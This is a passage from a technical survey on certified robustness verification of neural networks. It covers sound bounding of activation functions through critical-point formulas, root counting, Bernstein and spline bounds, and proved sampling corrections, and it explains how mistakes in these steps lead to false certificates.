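| ELU | 0 < m ≤ 1 | log m, and 0 |

For any other slope, f(x) − mx only rises or only falls, so checking the ends of the interval is enough. Kern and colleagues list log m for ELU even when m is greater than 1, where it is not a solution. This adds one unnecessary evaluation but does not change the result, provided the point lies in the interval.

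For tanh on [−2, 2] with slope 0.5, the interior candidates are artanh(±√0.5) ≈ ±0.881. The values of tanh(x) − 0.5x are about 0.036 at −2, −0.266 at −0.881, 0.266 at 0.881 and −0.036 at 2, so the upper offset is about 0.266 and the lower one about −0.266. When the verifier tunes the slope m, it only has to put the new value into the formula. In tests, SLiR took less time with these formulas than with envelopes, and certified at least as many images.

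### When the formula is wrong or incomplete

The guarantee does not cover mistakes in the algebra that produces the candidates. For example, the inverse of tanh is artanh, which is easy to confuse with arctan, the inverse of the ordinary tangent. In the example above, this mistake gives a candidate at arctan(0.707) ≈ 0.615, where tanh(x) − 0.5x is only 0.240. The upper line would then be 0.5x + 0.240, which runs below tanh near x = 0.881. Suppose the margin is 0.25 + 0.5x − tanh(x) and the verifier checks x₀ = 0 up to distance 2. With the wrong offset, it computes a minimum margin of about 0.01 and issues a certificate. The true minimum is about −0.016, and the network's answer changes at x ≈ 0.67.

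A few spot checks might not reveal this mistake. On [−0.4, 0.4] with slope 0.95, the two formulas give upper offsets that differ by only about 0.00001, because arctan and artanh nearly agree close to zero and the curve is flat near its peak. Substituting the candidate back into the equation is more reliable. At x = 0.615, the derivative of tanh is about 0.70 instead of the required 0.5.

A correct formula can also miss some solutions. Kern and colleagues cover the sine function, for which the equation is cos x = m. The inverse cosine returns only the solution between 0 and π, but there are infinitely many others. On [0, 10] with slope −0.1, it gives x ≈ 1.67, where sin(x) + 0.1x ≈ 1.16. One full period later, at x ≈ 7.95, the same expression is about 1.79. Kern and colleagues prove that successive peaks rise when m is negative and fall when m is positive, so for any nonzero slope the verifier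 only has to check the last or the first peak in the interval, respectively. They do the same for the valleys.

HardSwish, an approximation of Swish that takes less compute, shows why the proposition requires f to have a derivative. It is 0 for x ≤ −3, x(x + 3)/6 between −3 and 3, and x for x ≥ 3, with kinks at −3 and 3. On [2, 4] with slope m = 1.2, the equation f′(x) = m has the solution x = 2.1, which is a local minimum of f(x) − 1.2x. The largest value of f(x) − 1.2x among this point and the two endpoints is −0.733. At the kink x = 3 the value is −0.6, so a verifier that applied the proposition without adding the kinks would place its upper line 0.133 too low.

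The approach leaves fewer formulas to derive by hand. For the one-variable functions that SLiR and α-CROWN both support, Kern and colleagues count 154 lines of code in SLiR and 1,340 in α-CROWN. But an error in any remaining formula would still make the bounding lines invalid.

### Checking a finished line at four points

The candidate theorem can also be used to test whether a line proposed by any method is valid. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) does this for companies that want to prove a network robust without disclosing its weights. Its system, PANDA, uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Every calculation inside such a proof takes a lot of computation, so the company first runs CROWN outside the proof. Inside the proof, it shows that each step of CROWN's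 arithmetic is correct, but for the tangent lines it shows only that they are valid and does not repeat the search that found them.

Their theorem applies to S-shaped functions σ that are increasing and bounded, with a continuous derivative that rises strictly up to x = 0 and falls strictly afterwards. Sigmoid, tanh and arctan all qualify. The derivative has its maximum B at zero, which is ¼ for sigmoid and 1 for tanh and arctan.

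Under these assumptions, the curve has any slope a between 0 and B at exactly two points, z₁ to the left of zero and z₂ to the right. The derivative must approach zero on both sides, since otherwise σ would grow without limit. It therefore rises from near zero to B and falls back, taking each value in between once on each side of zero. If a equals B, the two points coincide at zero.

Let h(x) = ax + b be a proposed upper line. By the candidate theorem, the gap h(x) − σ(x) is smallest at l, at u, or at z₁ or z₂ if they lie in the interval. So the line is valid exactly when the gap is nonnegative at these points, and there are at most four of them, however wide the interval is.

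To apply this test directly, the company would have to declare for each of z₁ and z₂ whether it lies inside the interval. That would leak information about l and u, which depend on the secret weights. Zhong and colleagues therefore replace the test with conditions that have the same form in every case:

1. h(l) ≥ σ(l) and h(u) ≥ σ(u).
2. h(z₁) ≥ σ(z₁).
3. (u − z₂) · (h(z₂) − σ(z₂)) ≥ 0.

The product in condition 3 replaces the case analysis, and whoever checks the proof learns only that the product is not negative. If z₂ < u, the first factor is positive, so the second cannot be negative and the line is high enough at z₂. If z₂ = u, condition 1 covers it. If z₂ > u, it is outside the interval, so the line's height there is irrelevant.

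For tanh on [−1.5, 0.2], the line through the curve's endpoints has slope 0.649 and offset 0.068, and tanh has this slope at ±0.682. At z₂ = 0.682, which is outside the interval, the line is at 0.510 and the curve is at 0.593. Both factors in condition 3 are negative, so their product is positive and the line satisfies the condition.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. This line is still a valid upper bound if raised by 0.1, but its height at z₂ is then 0.610, above the curve, so the product is negative and the test rejects it. Zhong and colleagues prove that every line CROWN selects for these functions passes the test. A wrong rejection would lose a certificate but would not create a false one.

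The upper line needs fewer checks than the theorem lists. The gap has slope a − σ′(x), which is positive to the left of z₁, negative between z₁ and z₂, and positive to the right of z₂, so the gap has a peak at z₁ and a valley at z₂. A line that is high enough at the other points is therefore high enough at z₁, so condition 2 follows from the other two. For a lower line, the roles of z₁ and z₂ are reversed.

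With such a test, a search can stop early without losing soundness. On [−1.5, 1.5], CROWN's upper line for tanh should touch the curve at x ≈ 0.632. Suppose the binary search stops at 0.6, and the verifier draws the line from the left end of the curve through the curve's point at x = 0.6. The line has almost the right slope, but it crosses the curve at 0.6 and is about 0.0004 too low at z₂. Condition 3 therefore fails, and the verifier has to adjust the line before using it.

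All of this assumes exact arithmetic, but PANDA works with rounded integers and looks up σ and its derivative in tables. Zhong and colleagues found only small differences from ordinary CROWN in their tests, but acknowledge that they have not proved the rounded version sound.

### Activations without a usable formula

GELU, Swish and Mish, which are common in recent networks, don't fit either approach. They are not S-shaped, because they dip below zero for negative inputs and grow without limit for positive ones. Nor does algebra solve f′(x) = m for them. Swish, for example, is xσ(x), and the equation becomes

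σ(x) + xσ(x)(1 − σ(x)) = m,

with x both inside an exponential and outside it. Kern and colleagues enclose such functions between piecewise-linear envelopes instead.

Even for tanh, the formula for the points where the error can be largest no longer applies when the verifier compares tanh with a quadratic, because the quadratic's derivative still contains x. For sigmoid and tanh, Kochdumper and colleagues therefore sample the error and widen the result by an amount proved to be sufficient.

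A verifier may still be able to determine how many solutions there are and roughly where they lie. GELU is xΦ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its second derivative is φ(x)(2 − x²), where φ is the standard normal density, and this changes sign only at −√2 and √2. The first derivative therefore falls from 0 to about −0.129, rises to about 1.129 and then falls towards 1. For any slope m between 0 and 1, f′(x) = m has exactly one solution, on the rising stretch, where GELU curves upwards. This solution is the minimum of f(x) − mx, so the maximum over the interval is at an endpoint, which gives the exact upper offset without a solver.

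Only the lower offset depends on the solution. Because f′ increases between −√2 and √2, a verifier can bracket the solution by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval and keeping the half in which f′ crosses m. The second derivative of GELU never exceeds 0.8 in absolute value, so once the interval is 10⁻⁶ wide, the allowance ½Mδ² for a misplaced candidate is at most 4 × 10⁻¹³. The verifier can subtract this allowance from the lower offset.

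## Finding every critical point of polynomial and spline activations

For GELU, the second derivative showed how many solutions f′(x) = m could have. For a polynomial, the degree gives an upper limit. If f has degree n, where n is at least 2, the derivative of f(x) − mx has degree n − 1 and therefore at most n − 1 zeros. A complete candidate set needs at most n + 1 points, including the two ends of the input interval. There may be fewer real zeros than the limit allows, so if a verifier has found two zeros of a sixth-degree derivative, the degree doesn't show whether the other four are all complex and can be ignored, or include real zeros that it missed.

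High-degree polynomial activations are common in networks that run on encrypted data. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, explain that the standard encryption scheme for these networks allows only addition, multiplication and rotation of arrays. Developers therefore replace ReLU with a polynomial that is accurate over an expected input range and diverges outside it. They usually estimate that range from samples, which makes it too narrow for the same reason that a sampled maximum is too low. An attack that searched for legitimate inputs outside the sampled ranges corrupted the output for about 47 per cent of benign images on one classifier. Kern, Manino and colleagues propose using proved ranges instead and allowing each neuron its own polynomial, which cut the approximation error by a factor of at least 4.7. However, a verifier that needs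 offsets for such a network has to solve a separate root-finding problem at every neuron.

### Where the formulas stop

Formulas that use only arithmetic and roots give every zero of a polynomial up to degree four, so they give every critical point of a polynomial activation up to degree five. For higher degrees, the Abel–Ruffini theorem rules out a general formula of this kind, so the verifier needs numerical root finding. The verifier then loses the formula's guarantee that the list of zeros is complete. This is a bigger problem than rounding, which also affects the formulas because computers round square roots.

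The quartic q(x) = −x⁴ + 2x² + 0.5x, which produced a false certificate earlier, is still within reach of a formula. For slope m, the zeros of q′(x) − m are

x = (2/√3) cos((θ − 2πk)/3) for k = 0, 1, 2, where cos θ = 3√3(1 − 2m)/16.

With m = 0 this gives 1.057, −0.127 and −0.930. The formula works for slopes between about −1.04 and 2.04. Any other slope gives only one real zero, and the code needs a second formula for that case.

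Kochdumper and colleagues approximate activation functions by quadratics and call the extension to higher degrees "straightforward". For ReLU, this is true up to degree five, because a formula still gives the zeros of the approximation error's derivative on each side of the kink.

### Newton's method and companion matrices

Each run of Newton's method finds at most one zero. To find the next, a program can divide the polynomial by (x − r), where r is the zero it just found, and run the method again on the quotient. This works well for q′, since the first division leaves a quadratic. But if the derivative has degree seven, with three real zeros and four complex ones, the quotient after three divisions has no real zero, and Newton's method doesn't converge. The method can also fail to converge from a few unlucky starting points even when a real zero remains, so a failed run doesn't prove that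 the list is complete.

The zeros of a polynomial are the eigenvalues of its companion matrix, and standard routines compute all of them at once. For example, dividing 8x³ − 8x − 1, which is −2 times q′, by 8 gives x³ − x − 1/8. Its companion matrix has rows (0, 0, 1/8), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). NumPy's `roots` function finds zeros by this method.

The result is a list of complex numbers, and programs often keep only those whose imaginary part is zero or very small. This filter can discard real zeros that lie close together. For example, x² − 10⁻¹⁸ has the real zeros ±10⁻⁹, but an error of 10⁻¹⁶ in its constant term can turn them into roughly ±10⁻⁸i. Slope tuning can easily produce such close zeros. As m rises towards 2.04, two real zeros of q′(x) − m approach each other near x = 0.577. They merge when m reaches about 2.04 and are no longer real when m is larger.

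Losing such a pair costs very little. Let g be the function that the verifier is maximising, and suppose the filter discards a peak and a neighbouring valley at distance d from each other. On the far side of the valley, g rises until it reaches another candidate, which is at least as high as the valley. If the filter kept that candidate, the loss is at most the difference in height between the discarded peak and valley, and this is at most

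M₃d³/12,

where M₃ bounds the size of the third derivative between the two points. For q near 0.577, M₃ is about 14. Two zeros 0.001 apart therefore cost about 10⁻⁹, and two zeros 10⁻⁸ apart cost about 10⁻²⁴, far less than the rounding error in evaluating g.

At high degrees, however, rounding can remove zeros that are far apart. The x¹⁹ coefficient of the polynomial (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 20) is −210. James Wilkinson showed that changing this coefficient by 2⁻²³, about one ten-millionth, makes ten of the zeros complex. Rounding a number of that size to single precision can introduce an error 64 times as large as that change. Since the missing zeros are at least one unit apart, d³ is not small and the loss can be large.

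The filter can also fail on an easy polynomial. Some root finders use complex arithmetic and may return a real zero with an imaginary part of, say, 10⁻¹⁷. A program that accepts only exactly real numbers could then discard all three zeros of q′. Only the ends of [−1.5, 1.5] would remain as candidates, and the offset would be 0.1875 instead of 1.515. It is safer to drop the filter and evaluate g at the real part of every eigenvalue whose real part lies in the interval, because extra candidates do no harm. But this still doesn't prove that one of the points is close to the true maximum.

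### Counting the zeros

A Sturm sequence counts the real zeros of a polynomial in an interval without locating them. For a polynomial p, the steps are these:

1. Set p₀ = p and p₁ = p′.
2. Divide p₀ by p₁ and let p₂ be the remainder with its sign reversed. Divide p₁ by p₂ in the same way to get p₃, and continue until the remainder is zero.
3. Evaluate the whole sequence at each end of the interval and count how often the sign changes from one term to the next, skipping zeros.
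4. Subtract the count at the right end from the count at the left end. If p isn't zero at either end, the difference is the number of distinct real zeros in between.

For p = 8x³ − 8x − 1, the derivative is 24x² − 8. Multiplying any term by a positive number leaves its sign unchanged, so the verifier can use 3x² − 1 instead. The next two terms simplify in the same way to 16x + 3 and 1.

| x | 8x³ − 8x − 1 | 3x² − 1 | 16x + 3 | 1 | Sign changes |
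|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −16 | 5.75 | −21 | 1 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 2 | −0.25 | −5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 5.75 | 27 | 1 | 0 |

There are three sign changes at −1.5 and none at 1.5, so q′ has exactly three zeros in the interval. The two middle rows show that one lies between −1.5 and −0.5, one between −0.5 and 0, and one between 0 and 1.5. The verifier can now locate each zero more precisely by bisection. After 21 halvings, the bracket around the right-hand zero is narrower than 10⁻⁶. Evaluating q anywhere in the bracket and adding the allowance ½Mδ², with M = 23, gives a valid upper offset that is at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ too high.

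The count depends on signs, so rounding a value close to zero can change it. The verifier can prevent this by computing with exact fractions, since every floating-point weight can be written as a fraction. The numerators and denominators grow with each division, which makes the method slow at high degrees.

Descartes' rule of signs leads to a simpler test. A polynomial has at most as many positive zeros as there are sign changes in its list of coefficients, and the difference is always even. To apply the rule between l and u, the verifier substitutes x = (l + uy)/(1 + y), which covers the interval as y runs through the positive numbers, and clears the denominator. For 8x³ − 8x − 1 between 0 and 1.5, the result is

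14y³ − 27y² − 15y − 1.

The sign changes once, so there is exactly one zero. Between −1.5 and 0 there are two sign changes, so there are either two zeros or none. Splitting that interval at −0.75 gives one change in each half, so each half contains exactly one zero.

Slope tuning doesn't require a new count each time, because the second derivative doesn't depend on m. For q it is −12x² + 4, which is zero at x = ±0.577. These two points divide the interval into three stretches, on which q′ falls, rises and falls again. From left to right, the values of q′ at the ends of these stretches are 8, −1.04, 2.04 and −7. For any slope m between −1.04 and 2.04, q′(x) = m therefore has exactly one solution on each stretch, and bisection will find it.

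### Bounds without roots

A verifier can also bound a polynomial without finding any critical points, by writing it in Bernstein form. On [l, u], let t = (x − l)/(u − l), which runs from 0 to 1. Any polynomial of degree n is a sum of terms bᵢBᵢ(t), where

Bᵢ(t) = C(n, i) tⁱ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

and C(n, i) is the binomial coefficient. The functions Bᵢ are never negative on the interval, and by the binomial theorem they add up to (t + 1 − t)ⁿ = 1. The polynomial's value is therefore a weighted average of the coefficients bᵢ, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them.

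For q on [−1.5, 1.5], the coefficients are −1.3125, 4.6875, −6.5625, 5.4375 and 0.1875. The first and last are the values of q at the two ends. The largest, 5.4375, is a sound upper bound, but the true maximum is only 1.515. Interval arithmetic gives a slightly tighter bound here, 5.25.

Subdivision tightens the bound quickly. To split an interval in half, the verifier averages neighbouring coefficients, then averages the averages, until a single number is left. The first number in each row gives the coefficients for the left half, and the last number in each row gives those for the right half (in reverse order). For q, the rows after the original five coefficients are:

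- 1.6875, −0.9375, −0.5625, 2.8125
- 0.375, −0.75, 1.125
- −0.1875, 0.1875
- 0

The left half has the coefficients −1.3125, 1.6875, 0.375, −0.1875 and 0, and the right half has 0, 0.1875, 1.125, 2.8125 and 0.1875. The bound for the whole interval is now 2.8125, whereas interval arithmetic still gives 5.25 after the same split. Branch and bound continues like this:

| New split at | Number of pieces | Upper bound on q |
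|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 5.4375 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.8125 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.734 |
| 1.125 | 4 | 1.688 |
| −0.75 | 5 | 1.557 |

Any of these bounds is a valid offset for a flat upper line. For a line with slope m, the verifier first subtracts mx from each piece. The Bernstein coefficients of mx are n + 1 evenly spaced values from ml to mu, so changing the slope takes only n + 1 subtractions per piece.

### Bernstein polynomials in verifiers

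*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) computes which states a physical system can reach when a neural network controls it. It approximates an activation function f by a polynomial p of degree k, using the values of f at k + 1 evenly spaced points as the Bernstein coefficients. The verifier then needs the largest gap between p and f, which usually means finding critical points.

For ReLU on an input interval that extends on both sides of zero, one evaluation of the Bernstein polynomial p gives the exact error range, whatever the degree. ReLU is convex, so p is also convex and never falls below it. The slope of p is at least 0 at the left end and at most 1 at the right end, and because the slope of a convex function never decreases, it stays between 0 and 1 throughout. ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so as the input increases, the gap between p and ReLU cannot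 shrink before zero or grow after it. The gap is therefore largest at zero, where it equals p(0).

On [−1, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 is 0.25(x + 1)², the same quadratic that Kochdumper and colleagues' formula gives. On [−1, 3], the Bernstein quadratic has an error range 0.5625 wide, slightly wider than the 0.521 for Kochdumper and colleagues' quadratic, but the verifier doesn't have to find the critical point at 5/3. A Bernstein polynomial of degree 4 reduces the width to 0.316. Huang and colleagues use this result only for ReLU. For tanh and sigmoid, they sample the error and add a correction.

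Later work used these easily computed bounds more widely. *PolyARBerNN* (2022) presents a solver for polynomial inequalities that combines Bernstein and Taylor approximations with a neural network, and describes it as sound and complete. Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues (2023) approximated activation functions with Bernstein polynomials, partly because bounding the resulting polynomials takes little computation. In *DeepBern-Nets*, Khedr and Shoukry used Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLU as the network's activation functions, to keep an incomplete verifier's bounds from loosening with depth.

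### Learned splines in Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), every connection has its own learned activation function, and each neuron adds up the results. These functions are usually splines, which consist of polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots. *KANtize* (2026) explains that any spline is a weighted sum of B-splines, which are overlapping bumps that are each zero outside a few neighbouring knot intervals (four for a cubic B-spline). Training adjusts the weights, which are the spline's coefficients.

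For a cubic spline, an exact candidate set is easy to compute. Subtracting mx leaves a cubic on each piece, and the quadratic formula gives the zeros of its derivative. The candidates are the ends of the input interval, the knots inside it and at most two zeros per piece, so a spline with three pieces has at most ten. A cubic spline normally has no kinks at its knots, but checking them avoids missing a zero at a knot if rounding pushes it outside both neighbouring pieces. The knots of a degree-1 spline are kinks, so the verifier must check them.

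The original KAN design adds a multiple of Swish to each spline, so the quadratic formula no longer gives the critical points of the sum. A verifier can bound the two parts separately and add the bounds, which is sound but looser.

The coefficients also bound the spline without requiring its critical points. *Ultrafast On-Chip Online Learning via Spline Locality in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) proves that a spline always lies between its smallest and largest coefficients. The argument is the same as for Bernstein polynomials, because B-splines are also never negative and add up to 1.

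However, the bumps add up to 1 only on the range the grid was built for. Beyond it they taper off, and the spline falls to zero unless the program extends it differently. If every coefficient is 2, the theorem gives a lower bound of 2 inside the grid, but an input far enough outside it produces 0. For intervals that extend beyond the grid, a sound verifier has to include zero in the output range.

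The coefficient bound can be too wide, but only by a limited factor. *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) cites a standard result that the largest coefficient, in absolute value, is at most a constant times the largest absolute value of the spline, where the constant depends only on the spline's order. For example, a cubic spline with evenly spaced knots and coefficients that alternate between 1 and −1 only ranges from −1/3 to 1/3, so the coefficient bound is three times too wide.

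Converting each piece to Bernstein form can remove this slack. With evenly spaced knots, four B-spline coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃ affect each cubic piece, and its Bernstein coefficients are

(c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂)/6, (2c₁ + c₂)/3, (c₁ + 2c₂)/3 and (c₁ + 4c₂ + c₃)/6.

For −1, 1, −1, 1 these are 1/3, 1/3, −1/3 and −1/3, which gives the exact range.

### How recent KAN papers bound their activations

As far as their descriptions show, neither of the two 2026 papers that apply such bounds to the robustness or output ranges of KANs uses any of these methods. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) replaces each activation function with straight pieces plus an error bound, then uses an optimiser to compute the network's output range. It assigns more pieces to the activations that affect the output most.

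Schwartz and colleagues' implementation measures the difference between the activation function and its replacement at 1,000 evenly spaced points and takes the largest value as the error, which can be an underestimate. An appendix proves that adding the spacing times the sum of the two functions' steepest slopes corrects for the gaps between points. For an input range 2 units wide and slopes of up to 1, this would add about 0.004 per activation. They didn't implement the correction because it was "negligible for the cases that we examined manually". The method in the paper is sound, but the published numbers come from this implementation, which is unsound without the correction.

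The true shortfall is probably much smaller than 0.004, because the error curve is flat at its peaks. On a weather model with about 22,000 parameters, Schwartz and colleagues report an output range 0.511 wide, compared with 0.715 for interval arithmetic. Sampling error is unlikely to explain that difference, but it could produce a false certificate when the margin is close to zero. The quadratic formula would not have helped, because the test networks used Gaussian bumps instead of B-splines, and there is no general formula for the critical points of a sum of several Gaussians.

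*KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes interval arithmetic for KANs in which each spline contributes its exact minimum and maximum over the input interval. That would be sound, but the paper gives no method for computing them, and neither it nor Schwartz and colleagues' paper links to code. Meymani and Razavi-Far's certified results don't depend on these intervals, because they all come from randomized smoothing. They used the intervals only to train networks, which they then tested with attacks.

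Another option is to design splines with no interior extrema. Schwartz and colleagues describe a KAN variant whose splines are guaranteed to be monotonic. Evaluating the network at two corners of a box of inputs gives its output range over that box.

### Certified approximation in numerical libraries

Developers of mathematical software faced this problem earlier. A library typically computes functions such as exp and sin from polynomial approximations, and its accuracy guarantee depends on the largest error over an interval. Chevillard and Lauter, in *A certified infinite norm for the implementation of elementary functions*, insist that a safe implementation must never underestimate that error. They found earlier methods unsafe, too loose or too laborious, and developed an algorithm that validates its own result.

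Work in this field usually separates finding a polynomial from proving its error bound. The polynomial can come from any program, just as a line's slope can come from any method. One way to prove the bound is to replace the original function with a second polynomial that is much more accurate than the first and has a proven error bound of its own. The difference between the two polynomials is also a polynomial, so root isolation can find all its critical points. A verifier could bound the gap between tanh and a quadratic in the same way.

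In *Reducing Overestimation in Interval Neural Networks Using Certified Polynomial Approximations and Partitioning*, Reyna-Cruz, Ruiz-Rohena and colleagues use Sollya, a tool for developing numerical code, to apply this model to activation functions. They describe their error bounds as certified, but compute them with Sollya's `dirtyinfnorm` command, which only estimates the maximum numerically and can return a value that is too low. Sollya's separate `supnorm` command computes a safe bound.

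Their enclosures are probably still correct because they are so loose. For tanh on [−2, 2], three polynomials of degree 5 give a range of ±1.378, while the true range is ±0.964 and the estimated approximation errors are below 0.0004. A single polynomial gives ±4.306, mainly because interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. The Bernstein coefficients of a comparable polynomial stay within about ±1.45 without partitioning the interval.

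A safe routine may fail to return a bound. Inria's *supnorm fails on an rather easy case*, a report in Sollya's issue tracker, describes a degree-7 approximation of log(1 + x) on a very short interval. `supnorm` returned an error, with a warning that it could not compute a safe enclosure.

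## Sampling or gradient search followed by a proved correction

Where no formula gives the critical points, a verifier can still use a numerical search if it proves a bound on the search's error. Usually, the verifier first finds a tight line by any method, even if the line crosses the activation function. It then computes a proved upper bound on how far the function rises above the line anywhere on the input interval, and raises the line by that amount. As with slopes and offsets, only the second step affects soundness.

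### The sampling correction

Suppose a verifier evaluates a function g on a grid with spacing h that includes both ends of the interval, and L is a Lipschitz constant for g there. The true maximum is at some point x*, and the nearest grid point xᵢ is at most h/2 away. Over that distance g can change by at most Lh/2, so

g(x*) ≤ g(xᵢ) + Lh/2 ≤ largest sample + Lh/2.

For the quartic q(x) = −x⁴ + 2x² + 0.5x on [−1.5, 1.5], the slope is steepest at the left end, which gives L = 8. A spacing of 0.01 gives 301 grid points and a correction of 0.04. The largest sample is 1.51472, at x = 1.06, so the corrected offset is 1.55472. This offset is valid but larger than necessary, because the true maximum is 1.51475 and a correction of 0.00003 would have been enough. The earlier grid with spacing 0.5, which led to a false certificate for the margin 1.51 − q(x), would have needed a correction of 2.

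A bound M on the second derivative gives a much smaller correction. If the maximum is inside the interval, the slope there is zero and the nearest grid point is at most δ = h/2 away, so the correction ½Mδ² is Mh²/8. If the maximum is at an end of the interval, the grid already includes it. For q, M is 23, so the correction at spacing 0.01 falls from 0.04 to 0.0003.

### Sigmoid and tanh against a quadratic

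Kochdumper and colleagues use the first kind of correction when they replace sigmoid or tanh with a quadratic g. The error is d(x) = μ(x) − g(x), where μ is the activation function. They need a bound on the slope of d, μ′ − g′, to choose the grid spacing.

The slope of μ is always between 0 and B, where B is ¼ for sigmoid and 1 for tanh. The slope of g is a straight line, so on [l, u] it stays between its values at the two ends. Call the smaller of these p and the larger r. Then d′ is at least 0 − r and at most B − p, which gives the Lipschitz constant

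L = max(|r|, |B − p|).

They choose the spacing so that d changes by at most 0.001 from one sample to the next. They then add 0.001 to the largest sampled error and subtract 0.001 from the smallest. The resulting range contains every true error and is at most 0.001 too wide on each side. Half that correction would be enough, because no point is more than half a spacing from the nearest sample.

The paper gives the same range for d′, but the second term of its spacing formula is |B − r|, which seems to be a misprint for |B − p|. For tanh on [−1, 5] and its second-order Taylor expansion at the midpoint, one of the quadratics the paper suggests, p ≈ −0.338 and r ≈ 0.479. The derivation then gives L = 1.338, while the printed formula gives 0.521. The slope of d near x = 0 is about 0.66, so 0.521 is not a valid Lipschitz constant.

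The error range would still be correct because the correction is doubled. With the wider spacing, d can change by about 0.0006 between any point and the nearest sample, which is less than the 0.001 the method adds. But a programmer who copied the printed formula and also halved the correction would lose the guarantee.

### Lines fitted to samples

LinSyn, which Paulsen and Wang developed for arbitrary activation functions, replaces the Lipschitz constant with an automated proof. For an upper line, it works as follows:

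1. Evaluate the function at evenly spaced points. Among all lines that are at or above the function at those points, use linear programming to find the one with the least area under it.
2. Estimate how far the function rises above this line, using the local optimiser L-BFGS-B. Raise the line by the estimate plus 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.
3. Ask dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, to prove that the function never exceeds the line. If the proof fails, raise the line by another 10⁻⁶ and try again.

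For example, if the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5] is sampled at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75, the best line for these samples passes through the sigmoid at 0.25 and 1.5, with slope 0.204 and offset 0.511. Between those two points the sigmoid rises above the line, by up to 0.016 near x = 0.91. Step 2 removes this violation.

In step 3, dReal uses branch and bound with interval arithmetic, and stops when it has proved every piece or found a tiny piece that it cannot rule out. That piece may be a false alarm, so LinSyn raises the line slightly more than the estimate requires.

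LinSyn returns a line only after dReal has proved it, so a missed peak makes the procedure slower but not unsound. If L-BFGS-B fell short by 0.998, as gradient ascent did on the quartic, step 3 would need about a million attempts, but Paulsen and Wang report that the whole procedure usually takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of lines.

The LinSyn paper compares its method with auto_LiRPA, a bound-propagation library that breaks unfamiliar functions into simpler operations. For example, auto_LiRPA treats Swish as x multiplied by sigmoid(x), and its bound on the product doesn't account for both factors depending on the same x. On a digit classifier with GELU, auto_LiRPA certified 1 per cent of the correctly classified test images in 359 seconds, while LinSyn certified 72 per cent in 814 seconds. On a language network whose activation functions multiply two separate variables,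 decomposition loses little precision, and auto_LiRPA did slightly better, certifying 93 per cent to LinSyn's 91.

LinSyn does not guarantee that its line is close to the tightest one, but *SOL*, by Biktairov and Deshmukh, does. The area between an upper line and the function depends on the line only through its height at the midpoint of the interval, so the tightest line is the valid one that is lowest there. The lowest line that stays on or above the function at the sampled points is no higher at the midpoint than this tightest line. If raising it by η makes it valid, the raised line is at most η higher at the midpoint than the tightest line.

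To find η, SOL divides the interval into cells and samples the centre of each. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, its value anywhere in a cell of half-width δ differs from its value at the centre by at most Lδ. The fitted line is no steeper than L either, so a gap of 2Lδ at the centre proves that the line lies above the function throughout the cell. Where the gap is too small by more than a set tolerance, SOL splits the cell and fits the line again. When no such cells remain, it raises the line by the tolerance and stops. Most of the splitting happens where the line touches the function. There, SOL can use a second test, based on how fast the slope changes, which requires a much smaller gap.

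On the GELU digit classifier, Biktairov and Deshmukh report 73 per cent certified in 100 seconds with SOL, against 72 per cent in 430 seconds with LinSyn on the same machine. Reducing the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ tripled SOL's running time and narrowed the network's output bounds by less than 1 per cent. More precise offsets would therefore barely tighten the bounds here, and a verifier can use a larger correction than necessary with little loss of precision.

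LinSyn and SOL both prove a new line for every neuron while the verifier runs, whereas Paulsen and Wang's example-guided method does most of its computation in advance. As Kern and colleagues describe it, the method divides possible input intervals into groups, such as all those with l between −9 and −8 and u between −1 and 0. For each interval, it predicts a good tangent point and draws the tangent there. It then raises the line by the largest violation over the whole group, which makes the line valid but sometimes much too high. Kern and colleagues show examples for Mish in which the group was too coarse or the predicted tangent point was poor. For intervals that extend outside [−10, 10], the method falls back on decomposition.

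### Searches that only guide the choice of line

A search can also help to choose a line without supplying any number that the proof uses. The input interval [l, u] that a verifier computes for a neuron is usually wider than the neuron's real input range, so a line that is tight over [l, u] may be loose over the real range. The real range is too hard to compute, but the verifier can run the network on sample inputs, and the values the neuron receives give a range inside the real one.

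*A Tale of Two Approximations* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents DualApp, a method for S-shaped functions that uses both ranges. DualApp finds the inner range by running random inputs through the network, or by moving the original input one step along each neuron's gradient. It then draws a line that suits the inner range and checks whether the line is valid over the whole proved interval. If it isn't, DualApp uses an ordinary line for the proved interval instead.

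Suppose the proved interval for a tanh neuron is [−2, 1], but the sampled inputs only send it values from −1 to 0.5. The tangent at −2 is a valid lower line, and it equals −0.82 at x = 0. The tangent at −1 equals −0.34 there, much closer to tanh(0) = 0. It also passes the four-point test for S-shaped functions, so it is valid on all of [−2, 1]. If the samples missed an input that sends −1.8 to the neuron, this line is still below tanh at that point, though further below than the tangent at −2.

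A verifier that used the inner range as its input interval would lack this protection. Xue and colleagues report that their approach raised the certified distance, compared with earlier tools, by 10.64 per cent on average and by up to 66.53 per cent.

### Rotated and shifted images

The same two stages apply when the allowed change is a rotation, a shift or a change of scale. For a rotation, the certificate covers every angle in a range, and each pixel's brightness is a function of the angle. This function is hard to handle exactly. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that interpolation between neighbouring pixels can give the function kinks, so a search for points of zero slope can miss its maxima and minima.

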